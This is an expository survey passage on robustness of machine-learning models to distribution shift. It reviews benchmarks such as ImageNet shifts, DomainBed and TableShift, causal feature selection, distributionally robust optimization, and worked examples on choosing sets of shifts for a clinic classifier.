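In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to artificial changes, such as noise or adversarial perturbations, carries over to natural shifts, where the photographs are unaltered. They tested 204 networks that sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. These included 78 ordinary networks, 86 with some robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data. The seven natural shifts included a repeat of ImageNet's test set with new photographs, objects in unusual scenes, and frames from videos.

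A network that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually also more accurate on the new photographs, so a higher score there doesn't show that a technique made the network more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore compared each network f with the trend among ordinary networks:

effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is the accuracy after the shift, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from acc₁. A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in acc₂ when a technique is added to a given network. Suppose a network scores 76% on the standard test and 64% after the shift. With a robustness technique added, it scores 60% on the standard test and 52% after the shift, where the trend predicts 47%. Its effective robustness is 5 points, but its relative robustness is −12 points, so the original network is the better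 choice.

On the four shifts that used differently collected images, a network's accuracy on the standard test images predicted its accuracy on the shifted images well, with r² between 0.83 and 1.00. Most robustness techniques left networks on this trend line. Among the more accurate networks, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, but the paper's examples were only one or two percentage points above the line, and one network trained on 300 million images was not above it at all.

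Adversarial training did better on video, where networks had to classify the worst of several neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the trend on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. Neighbouring frames are probably the closest natural counterpart to the small pixel changes used in adversarial training, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the protection.

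Networks trained on larger, web-scale datasets later did well on many kinds of image, but much of their apparent robustness came from training data that already included the test domains. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They divided a web collection into natural images and renditions, such as drawings, and trained CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, on various mixtures. When CLIP was trained on only one kind, its ability to generalize fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. Training data that covers the test domains is useful to a designer who can collect it, but it doesn't help with a domain that nobody has collected.

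### Specialized algorithms against tuned ordinary training

Methods that learn from several environments had a similar setback. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets in a common testbed they built, called DomainBed. The algorithms included ERM, Group DRO, invariant risk minimization and several methods that make the features look alike in every environment. For each test, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment, trained on the others and tried 20 random settings per algorithm. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Carefully tuned ERM matched the best methods across all the datasets.

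DomainBed's ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four familiar datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Part of that lead probably came from a larger network and from random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts. These don't explain how ERM compared with the other algorithms in DomainBed, because every algorithm there had the same advantages.

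The study also showed how much the results depend on the choice of settings. A designer can choose the settings that do best on held-out data from the training environments, or leave out one training environment at a time and test on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared both rules with an "oracle" that chooses settings using data from the test environment, which they don't consider a valid way to run a benchmark.

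The coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimization show why the rule for choosing settings matters. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so both rules favour a model that uses colour, although colour is usually wrong in the test environment. Either rule can choose settings that disable the protection the designer wanted. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

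DomainBed later grew to 14 algorithms. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that DomainBed revealed that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation. The same paper notes that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still performed much worse on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets.

### Records of people and places

Tabular data, such as hospital or census records, may behave differently from images. A photograph usually contains everything needed to label it, but a census record leaves out many things that affect a person's income.

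Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In each task, the training and test data differed in a real attribute, such as region, school or type of insurance. The benchmark includes only tasks on which a well-tuned boosted-tree model lost accuracy on the test data. The loss ranged from 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in another region to 34.5 for predicting whether pupils at another school would answer a question correctly.

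No robust method consistently beat the ordinary ones. Some lost less accuracy under the shift, but they were less accurate before it. Across all tasks and methods, accuracy before the shift and the change in the outcome's frequency together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. Methods designed for changes in that frequency didn't remove this dependence. The comparison puts DRO at a disadvantage, because the DRO methods used plain neural networks while the strongest ordinary models used trees.

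Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked at what kind of shift caused such losses. They trained 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, on census and traffic data from different places and years. Using the method of *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), they divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. They examined 169 pairs of training and deployment data on which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift was the main cause in at least 80% of them. (The paper gives 80% in one place and 87.2% in another.)

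The table shows seven of their settings. The last column shows how well a method's accuracy on the training population predicted its accuracy on the new population, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation).

| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
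| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift by resampling one state's data. The relation is strong only for that shift and the change from 2010 to 2017. TableShift also reports a strong linear trend, with a correlation of 0.81, but that figure pools 15 tasks of different difficulty. A trend across tasks can arise because easy tasks stay easy, even if it is little help in choosing a method for a given task.

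DRO was competitive in three of the seven settings and did worse in the others, and its results varied greatly with the configuration. It improved noticeably when Liu and colleagues used data from the new population to choose the configuration, but tree models improved too. In August 2025, a revision of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extended it to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning affected performance more than the choice of shift set or its radius, so comparing a robust neural network with ordinary trees gives weaker evidence about DRO.

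The move from California to Puerto Rico shows what can cause a concept shift. Liu and colleagues looked for the groups of people on whom models fitted to the two places disagreed most. For a tree model, these were mainly college-educated people in fields such as business, law and education. They guessed that language mattered, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census. This cut the loss of accuracy from about 10 points to about 2. Adding the same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

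This is the problem of the unmeasured cause from the discussion of causal models. Reweighting could not have added English proficiency to the table. A designer would have had to look at some data from Puerto Rico or know enough about the place to suspect the cause.

### Causal features against all features

Causal knowledge might help people choose better features for a model. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features. They classed a feature as "causal" if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider group of "arguably causal" features also includes those with a plausible effect on the outcome or an effect in both directions.

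For diabetes, four of the 25 features were treated as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The wider group had 17 features, including weight and exercise, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure was treated as an effect of the disease. The models were trained on data from some racial groups and then made predictions for others.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in the old and new domains, within the margin of error. They usually lost no more accuracy between domains than the causal models did, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less. In five tasks, the researchers could identify effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain every time. Invariant risk minimization and similar methods did no better than an ordinary model with the arguably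 causal features. Invariant causal prediction, the method that tests subsets of features, returned any features in only one of six tasks.

These results are strong evidence against the common advice to drop non-causal features whenever a model will face a new population. They are weaker evidence against the theorem behind that advice, for several reasons that Nastl and Hardt discuss.

The researchers chose the causal features by judgement and probably made some mistakes. To check for these, they removed or added one feature at a time and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of these subsets beat the full set, except in the task about pupils' answers. There, removing the skill that a question tested improved accuracy at new schools, although the skill clearly affects whether a pupil answers correctly. These checks don't help if the selection left out many causes at once. For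 two intensive-care tasks, only five of 7,491 features counted as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the more common outcome.

Nastl and Hardt also doubt that such tables meet the theorem's requirements that all the direct causes be included and that the outcome's mechanism stay the same. They point out that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee, but much less in California. The concept shifts that Liu and colleagues found are consistent with a changed mechanism but don't prove it, since a new testing policy at the clinic also causes a concept shift without changing the outcome's mechanism.

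Finally, the shifts may have been too mild. In the linear example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, adding s to X₂ raises ordinary regression's error to 0.5 + s²/4, while the causal model's error stays at 1. Regression is better until s reaches 1.41, which is larger than the standard deviation of the noise in X₂. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did better only when the shift was strong.

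They also suggest why models that use all the features did well. If the domains are reweightings of one another, they argue, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but not if they also depend on the outcome, as when the clinic's doctors start testing mostly healthy patients.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Researchers call the close relation between accuracy before and after a shift "accuracy on the line". If this relation holds generally, a designer only needs to train the model that is most accurate on the available data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute this inference. They argue that popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful, so ERM's success on them is no evidence that it can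 withstand such shifts.

A shortcut can become less reliable and still be worth using. Suppose colour agreed with the label for 78% of the test digits, down from an average of 85% in training. A model that used colour would lose 7 points of accuracy but still beat any model that used only shape, which can be right for at most 75% of the images. Using colour becomes harmful once it is right less often than that. A benchmark that included only the drop to 78% would favour models that use colour and make invariance look useless.

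*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a line can appear because a benchmark averages over different kinds of cases. This averaging can hide harmful reversals, so their absence from the benchmarks doesn't show that they are rare in practice. Suppose one model is right on 70% of the common cases in a new hospital and 60% of a less common kind, which makes up a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 68%. A second model, which was more accurate at the old hospital, is right on 85% and 40%, or 76% overall. The second model is more accurate overall at both hospitals, but at the new one it is 20 points worse for a fifth of the patients.

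Their method, OODSelect, searches widely used benchmarks for subsets on which the line doesn't hold, and it finds coherent ones. This shows that harmful shortcuts occur in natural data, but not how often a deployment consists mainly of such cases, because the search selects for them, much as the opponent in CVaR selects a subpopulation with high losses. Neither argument shows that existing robust methods would do better on these cases. Testing that requires running the methods on benchmarks with harmful shifts. Nastl and Hardt suggest two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record system.

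In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objected to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in deployment. The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues support his objection for images, since larger datasets helped mainly when they added the right domains.

### Pretrained models and estimated feature sets

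Large-scale pretraining has also been applied to tables. TabPFN v2 is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of synthetic datasets, many of them generated from causal models. Given a whole training table and a new case, it predicts the outcome without further fitting. It beat boosted trees on several benchmarks whose training and test data came from the same distribution.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, compared TabPFN v2 with three tree models and three other neural networks, using shifts from TableShift and the benchmark of Liu and colleagues. They recommend it when the dataset is small, the classes are balanced and the shift is a covariate shift, but still consider trees the best general choice. Its performance fell substantially under concept shift. That isn't surprising, even for a network trained on causal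 models, because the table it receives comes from one distribution and contains no information about which relationships will change.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) later tested whether such models would benefit from knowing the causal graph when nothing shifts. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these features are known, the others add no information about the outcome. The researchers generated 3,450 synthetic tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 cases each. Training on the true boundary instead of all the features reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, 12% for TabPFN and 4% for boosted trees, which already ignore many useless features.

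The benefit comes from having less to estimate. In a linear model with normally distributed features, p coefficients and n cases, estimation adds an average of

σ²p/(n − p − 1)

to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 cases, this is 0.25 for 200 features and 0.02 for a boundary of 20. With 100,000 cases, both figures are close to zero. Leaving out a feature that belongs to the boundary is different, because the resulting error doesn't shrink as the data grow.

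In practice, the designer has to estimate the boundary, and this removed most of the advantage. One standard algorithm couldn't finish any task with 100 features within the computing budget, and the other two got no further than 200, short of the range where the true boundary helped most. At 200 features, the boundary estimated by one of these two beat the full set in 98.9% of tasks with ridge regression, but in only 37.4% with TabPFN. The algorithms tended to leave out too many features, which usually harms prediction more than keeping too many. The narrow causal selections of Nastl and Hardt may also have left out too many.

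### Finding out why a robust method lost

A robust method can lose to ERM because its shift set left out the actual shift, because the set included the shift but the shift was mild, or because training failed to produce a model with low robust risk. The method's accuracy on one new dataset isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

A designer can check for failed training by estimating the robust risk of both the robust model and the ERM model on held-out data from the training environments. If the robust model's risk is no lower, the designer can't tell from the result whether the set was a good choice. For example, Group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group in CelebA until Sagawa and colleagues regularized the network more strongly. In simulations, the designer can also give the method the true graph or boundary and see how much of the loss disappears.

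If the measured loss in deployment exceeds the robust risk by more than sampling error can explain, the set was wrong, because it did not contain the deployment distribution. This check requires labelled cases from the deployment and the same loss function for both figures. A loss below the robust risk does not show that the set was right, because distributions outside the set can also produce one.

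Under a mild shift, the robust model can meet its guarantee and still have a higher error than ERM. In the anchor regression example with γ = 4, the set covers shifts in X₂ of up to 2. At a shift of 1.2, the robust model's error is 0.76, below its robust risk of 0.83, but ordinary regression's error is 0.72. The robust model has the lower error only when the shift exceeds 1.41. A designer can look for such a crossing by simulating larger versions of the observed shift and plotting both errors against its size. If the curves cross at a size that could plausibly occur, the robust model offers some protection in return for its lower accuracy on smaller shifts. Otherwise, ERM is the better choice for that kind of shift.

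A method's settings complicate all these checks, because a radius that is too small, like the γ selected for the most unusual hospitals in the intensive-care study, can be mistaken for a poor choice of set. Retuning the method on a few labelled deployment cases can reveal whether the radius was the problem, provided that ERM is retuned on the same cases.

Labelled deployment cases can also help to choose between several possibly invariant models. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) argue that invariance methods have a poor record because the training data often don't identify the invariant features, and because even the right features may predict too weakly in a given deployment. For linear regression with enough training data and a limited shift in the features, they show that the number of labelled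 deployment cases needed is inversely proportional to the gap in error between the best candidate and the others, and that no algorithm can do substantially better. Halving the gap therefore doubles the number needed, but may quadruple it for ordinary cross-validation. Large shifts tend to widen the gap, which makes causal knowledge easier to use.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) splits the algorithms' error into components. On coloured digits, most algorithms achieved invariance in the training environments but not in the new one, which is a failure of estimation. On Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, enforcing invariance made the learned features less useful at new hospitals, so better optimization alone wouldn't have helped. The largest source of error changed with the method, the dataset,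 the strength of regularization and the length of training.

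## How to choose the set of shifts

The clinic's two classifiers show how much the choice of set matters. As before, A predicts "sick" for tested patients and "healthy" for the rest, while B predicts "healthy" for everyone. In training, half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The table gives each classifier's highest error within each of five sets of shifts, all of which cap the density ratio at 2.

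| What may change | Error of A | Error of B | Better guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 50% | A |
| Anything (the joint distribution) | 54% | 100% | A |
| Only the disease rate | 27% | 100% | A |
| Only the testing policy, in any way | 54% | 50% | B |
| Only the testing policy, by an equal change of up to 1 in the log odds for all patients | 31% | 50% | A |

If anything may change, the opponent doubles each classifier's error rate, as in the CVaR example with α = 0.5. If only the disease rate may change, the opponent can double it to 100%. B is then wrong about everyone, but A's error rate stays the same.

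If the testing policy may change in any way, the share of sick patients without a test and the share of healthy patients with one can each double to 54%. A then misclassifies 54% of each group, while B ignores testing, so its error rate stays at 50%. In the last row, the log odds of a test start at 1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy. Adding 1 to both raises the testing rates to 88% and 50%, so A misclassifies 12% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, or 31% overall. Subtracting 1 from both also gives 31%.

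B has the better guarantee in only one row, and that result depends on the cap. With a cap of 1.8 instead of 2, A's worst error would be 49%, lower than B's. A designer who picks B because of that row has to justify both the kind of change the row allows and the cap of 2.

### List the changes that deployment can bring

The designer has to start from some knowledge of what may change. At a hospital, the doctors, equipment technicians and records staff have this knowledge. For each change they expect, they should say what it would alter and what would stay the same. Their answers often determine which kind of set to use.

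| Change | What moves | Set that describes it |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of familiar patients | The shares of known groups, or a variable with no causes in the graph | Mixtures of the groups, or a limit on that variable alone |
| A new testing policy | Testing, given what doctors know about the patient | A bounded change in the log odds of a test |
| Noisier measurements | Recorded values, slightly and in no particular direction | A transport distance with fixed labels |
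| People adapting to the model | The features they can alter | Unlimited interventions on those features |
| A new scanner | Every image, in the same way | None without examples from the scanner |
| A new definition of the disease | The outcome, for the same patients | None without new labels |

For the last two changes, the designer needs new data more than a robust method, because usually no model could withstand a set of shifts wide enough to include them.

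### Find out what changed before

If a model has already lost accuracy somewhere, the designer can work out which part of the distribution was responsible. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky give a method for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, the one that Liu and colleagues applied to census and traffic data. It compares the old distribution P and the new distribution Q on the kinds of cases that occur in both. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of features x under P and Q. A shared distribution S gives x a probability proportional to

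p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is small whenever x is rare in either place. Let ℓ_P(x) and ℓ_Q(x) be the model's average loss on cases with features x in the old and new data. The change in average loss then has three parts:

E_Q[ℓ_Q] − E_P[ℓ_P] = (E_S[ℓ_P] − E_P[ℓ_P]) + E_S[ℓ_Q − ℓ_P] + (E_Q[ℓ_Q] − E_S[ℓ_Q])

The middle part compares cases with the same features, so it measures concept shift. The other two measure covariate shift, because only the mix of features differs in each. To estimate the parts, the analyst trains a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. If the two samples are the same size, the classifier's predicted probability that a case is new estimates q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), the weight that turns the old data into a sample from S.

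Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are over 65, and a model is wrong about 30% of them and 10% of younger patients, for an overall error of 14%. At a second hospital, 60% of patients are over 65, the error rates are 35% and 15%, and the overall error is 27%. In the shared distribution, 36% of patients are over 65. With that mix, the model's overall error would be 17.2% at the first hospital's error rates and 22.2% at the second's. Concept shift therefore accounts for 5 points of the 13-point rise. The older population accounts for the other 8, which are the 3.2 points between 14% and 17.2% and the 4.8 points between 22.2% and 27%.

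This split doesn't identify the mechanism that changed. In the clinic where 10% of patients are sick and testing rates are as usual, only the disease rate has changed, and A's error is still 27%. Yet the method gives a concept shift that adds 6 points and a covariate shift that removes 6.

With a causal graph, the analyst can instead replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients are sick and that it also tests 50% of the healthy instead of 27%, so that A's error rises from 27% to 47.7%. Changing the disease rate first adds nothing to the error, and then changing the testing policy adds 20.7 points. In the opposite order, testing adds 11.5 points and the disease rate adds 9.2. Averaged over both orders, testing adds 16.1 points and the disease rate adds 4.6. These averages are called Shapley values and come from a game-theory rule for dividing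 a joint result among its contributors.

Attribution needs labelled cases from the place where the model failed, and it explains the failure of one particular model. A shift that did no harm to that model could still harm its successor. Conditional-independence tests look for changed mechanisms directly, whatever their effect on the error. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, use them in three steps:

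1. An algorithm for causal discovery estimates the parents of each variable, with help from background knowledge.
2. The analyst pools two datasets and adds a variable E that records which dataset each case came from.
3. For each variable V, a statistical test checks whether V is independent of E given the parents of V. If it isn't, the mechanism of V differs between the datasets.

In the clinic where 10% of patients are sick, the overall testing rate is lower than in training, so comparing those rates alone would suggest that testing had changed. With enough data, the conditional-independence tests would correctly detect a change in disease and none in testing.

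A test can also miss a real change because the sample is small, or detect a trivial one because the sample is very large. If the graph leaves out a common cause, a change in that cause can look like a change in some other mechanism. A mechanism that has never changed may still change in the future. A designer should therefore use these tests to add to the experts' list and be reluctant to remove anything from it.

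### Set the radius from past differences

Past environments also give some idea of how far a distribution can move. For an adversarial set, researchers usually choose the radius by measuring the divergence between the training distribution and other distributions, often subsets of the training data. Avery and colleagues apply the same idea to each shifted mechanism separately. They model a variable as an intercept, a weighted sum of its parents and noise, and fit this equation to each subset. Each coefficient can then take any value between the smallest and largest fitted ones. In their simulated data, one coefficient is 5, 2 and 10 in the three training distributions, so the set allows anything from 2 to 10. They limit the mean and standard deviation of the noise similarly, then use an optimizer to look for the worst combination of values within these limits.

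They tested this on contextual bandit problems, in which a policy chooses an action for each case and the records show only the reward of the action taken. One dataset was simulated, and the other came from a Michigan experiment on five ways of encouraging people to vote, with five cities for training and five for testing. The largest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between parts of the training data was 2.25 in the simulation and 0.13 in the voting data. A KL set of radius δ contains every subpopulation that makes up at least e^(−δ) of the data. With δ equal to these divergences, that minimum share is 11% for the simulated data and 88% for the voting data.

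The researchers compared each method's estimate of a random policy's worst average reward with the actual worst. In the simulation, the structural equations gave the closest estimate, even when the causal graph was partly wrong, while the quadratic approximation of Thams and colleagues overestimated it. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the KL set gave an estimate of −86, and a version with separate KL limits for features and rewards gave −35. If the recorded rewards also lie between 0 and 1, reweighting them cannot produce a negative average, so these two estimates probably result partly from a failed optimization and not only from a large set.

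On the voting data, which allow a fairer comparison, both causal methods came close to the actual worst reward, while the two KL methods, with estimates of 0.10 and 0.17, were further off. When the researchers trained policies instead of evaluating one, the policies trained with the structural equations performed about as well on the worst distribution as those from the KL methods, or better, and their results varied less between runs.

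Two conditions in these tests helped the causal approach. In the simulation, no test shift was larger than those in training. The researchers also used the features of the test data, though not the rewards, to find out which variables had shifted. A designer who sets limits before seeing any deployment data has neither advantage.

The range of past values is a fairly weak limit when there are few environments. If the next environment and the k past ones are all equally likely to have the highest value of a coefficient, and equally likely to have the lowest, the next value falls outside the observed range with probability 2/(k + 1). This is 50% for three past environments, 20% for nine and 5% for thirty-nine. With several coefficients, the chance that at least one falls outside its range is usually higher. The environments must also be real ones, such as hospitals or years. Random halves of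 one dataset differ only by chance, so the distance between them doesn't measure how much the data will shift in deployment.

Choosing between two models may not require a precise radius. Suppose that in the clinic's records, the log odds of a test have risen or fallen by at most 0.6 for all patients together, and the gap between sick and healthy patients has changed by at most 0.3. Within these limits, A's worst error is 31%. Doubling both limits to be safe raises it to 38%, still well below B's 50%. The two classifiers tie only when the limits are almost seven times their original size, because the gap can then vanish. If half the patients are sick, A beats B whenever doctors test the sick more often than the healthy, and a doctor can judge that condition much more easily than a divergence.

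### Use what is known about the size or direction

Sometimes the designer knows how large the coming shift is but not which way it will go, or the reverse. Li and colleagues ask how to turn each kind of knowledge into a setting for DRO with a transport distance W and for robust satisficing. For an acceptable loss τ, robust satisficing solves

minimize k over models and k ≥ 0, such that E_Q[ℓ] − τ ≤ k · W(Q, P̂) for every Q

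Here P̂ is the training sample. The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the loss can rise above τ as the distribution moves away from P̂. The constraint applies at any distance from P̂.

The methods differ in a small example where the model is a number w between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − wz|, and z is always 1 in training. ERM gives w = 1, which has no training loss. DRO also gives w = 1 for any radius below 1, but for any radius above 1 it gives w = 0, where the loss is 1 whatever the value of z. Robust satisficing with τ = 0.5 gives w = 0.5. If z moves from 1 to 3, its loss is 0.5 at both values, while ERM's rises from 0 to 2. If z moves only to 1.2, ERM has the lower loss, 0.2 compared with 0.4.

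If the size of the shift is known, Li and colleagues use it as the radius and set τ to the ERM model's highest possible loss within that radius. If only the direction is known, the designer has to assume a size. The radius is then the distance to the assumed distribution, and τ is the ERM model's loss on that distribution. The error bounds favour DRO when the size is known, and can favour robust satisficing when the assumed size is far too small.

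Li and colleagues checked this in a simulation of a seller who stocks two products. Running out costs more than having stock left over, particularly for the second product. When demand shifted by a known amount in a random direction, DRO generally had lower costs than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ERM. When the direction was known and demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods could beat ERM even when the assumed size of the shift was much too small. If demand instead rose mainly for the first, both methods stocked extra of the wrong product, and assuming a larger shift made them worse.

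The opponent had to be restricted to changes in average demand because, with an unrestricted transport set of this type, DRO for such a problem gives the same answer as ERM, whatever the radius. A designer who varied only the radius would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the decision was already robust.

In a larger simulation with ten stores, demand rose by more or less than the planner assumed. Emergency orders cost 30 per unit, and advance orders cost 5, 10 or 20. When the assumed increase was too small, the robust methods generally cost less than ERM, and robust satisficing cost less than DRO if the error was large. When the assumed increase was too large and advance orders cost only 5, DRO led to such large orders that it cost considerably more than ERM or robust satisficing. DRO became more competitive with robust satisficing as advance orders became more expensive. The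 cost of a wrong radius therefore depends on the decision as well as the data, and planners can estimate it by running such a simulation with their own prices.

### Ask whether the worst case could happen

After choosing the set's shape and size, the designer can search it for the distribution on which the model does worst, show that distribution to an expert in the field, and revise the set in response. Thams and colleagues recommend this process, and their parametric sets make it practical because they describe the worst case with a short list of changed rates instead of a weight for every patient.

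In the clinic example, if the set allows any change in testing, the worst case is that doctors test 46% of the sick and 54% of the healthy. The designer should ask the doctors what could cause this. If they can think of nothing, the designer can limit how much the gap between the groups may change, which gives something like the last row of the table. In the new worst case, doctors test 88% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. A cheap rapid test could plausibly have that effect, so the designer keeps this shift in the set and takes the 31% seriously.

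But the doctors may also find a reason why healthy people could be tested more often than sick people. In an epidemic, they might diagnose obvious cases on sight and save the tests for doubtful ones, or a new rule might require a test before every routine operation. Either possibility would be a reason to keep the wider set and look for a better model than A or B, perhaps one that uses fever.

Revising the set after seeing where the model fails is risky, because removing a bad case makes the model look better. A designer can reduce this risk by excluding a distribution only for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a fact about how doctors order tests, and by writing that reason down. If the reason later stops being true, the designer should return the distribution to the set.

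A low worst-case error over a realistic set of shifts means only that the model performs well on average under each shift in the set. Thams and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that the model has no other problems. A model that infers patients' race from medical images, for example, may be objectionable even if small shifts barely affect its accuracy.

### Compare with ordinary training and with new labels

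A robust model is worth using only if it beats the alternatives, the simplest of which is ERM. Robust risk doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is. In the fourth row of the opening table, B's guarantee is 4 points better than A's, but A is 23 points better if nothing changes. If the worst testing policy has probability p and the present policy has probability 1 − p, A's expected error is (27 + 27p)%, which is lower than B's 50% unless p is more than about 85%. A designer who chooses B must therefore think the worst policy is very likely, or care much more about the worst outcome than the average one.

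Another alternative is to label some cases from the deployment. These can replace the old training data or help to choose between models trained on it. Kostin and colleagues work out in their 2026 paper when the second use pays off for linear regression with squared error. They start with M candidate models, each trained on the old data with a different subset of the features. Causal knowledge can shorten the list to the subsets that might be invariant. Let n be the number of labelled deployment cases, and let Δ be the gap between the deployment error of the best candidate and that of another. Leaving out constants, n labels are enough to exploit the best candidate if every gap satisfies

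Δ > log(M)/n

The required number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 2 candidates to 1,024 multiplies it by ten. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases has a weaker guarantee. With M candidates and n labels, it can lose about √(log(M)/n). For 8 candidates and 100 labels, log(M)/n is 0.02 and its square root is 0.14.

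To get the better rate, the procedure divides the labelled cases into two halves:

1. On the first half, it trains an ordinary regression and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that regression's. If no candidate survives, it returns the regression.
2. On the second half, it combines the surviving candidates into a weighted average and discards those too far from the average. It repeats this until it has nothing more to discard.

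The first step protects against a list on which every candidate is bad. With d features, the result has an excess error (the amount above the best linear model for the deployment) of at most about

min{ d/n, ε + m }

where ε is the excess error of the best candidate and m is the largest gap that the labels are too few to detect. The formula leaves out constants and a term that disappears as the old dataset grows. The guarantee also requires that the old data cover the features seen in deployment reasonably well, and that n be at least of the order of d log d.

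Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that has two causes and two effects. Deployment shifts both causes and one of the effects by t. A model that uses all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, while a model that leaves out the shifted effect has an error of 1/2 for every t. The four-feature model is better until t reaches about 1.22. At t = 1 the gap in error is 0.06, so telling the models apart takes roughly 18 labels times a constant. At t = 3 the gap is 0.83, and a few labels are enough. Near 1.22 the errors are so close that no realistic number of labels would separate the models, and the choice between them hardly matters.

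In their simulations of this example, 4 labels were enough for small and large shifts. For medium shifts, the procedure did worse than the invariant model, and the gap was larger when the list of candidates was longer. Using 8 labels removed much of the gap. On gene-expression data from a network with many unmeasured causes, no subset of features passed the test for invariance, so they had to start with all 512 subsets as candidates. Causal knowledge did not narrow the list, but the labels could still help to choose from it.

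The matching lower bound covers two candidates. With fewer than about 1/Δ labels, every method has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8, even with unlimited old data. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the factor log(M) is necessary for longer lists.

With enough labels, training on the new data alone is best. Suppose there are 100 normally distributed features and the noise has variance 1. By the earlier formula for estimation error, a regression on n new cases has an average excess error of 100/(n − 101). If the best causal candidate has an excess error of 0.02, the regression becomes more accurate than the candidate at about 5,100 cases. With fewer cases, the old data and the causal knowledge still help. If the candidate's excess error is 0.2, the regression needs only about 600 cases, barely more than the procedure needs for its guarantee to apply. A hospital that can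 confirm a few hundred diagnoses a month might reasonably skip the robust model in the second case.

### Watch for shifts outside the set

The chosen set can be too small or too large, and either mistake can increase the error. Suppose the clinic uses A and relies on the last row of the table, where the log odds change by at most 1 and A's error is at most 31%. If the log odds rise by 3, which is outside that set, doctors test 98% of the sick and 88% of the healthy, and A's error is 45%. If the clinic had instead allowed any change in testing and chosen B, its error would have been 50% from the first day, which is 23 points more than necessary if testing never changed.

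A misplaced set is harder to notice because increasing the radius may not reveal the problem. If the clinic allows only the disease rate to change, A's guaranteed error is 27% at any radius, but universal testing would raise the error to 50%.

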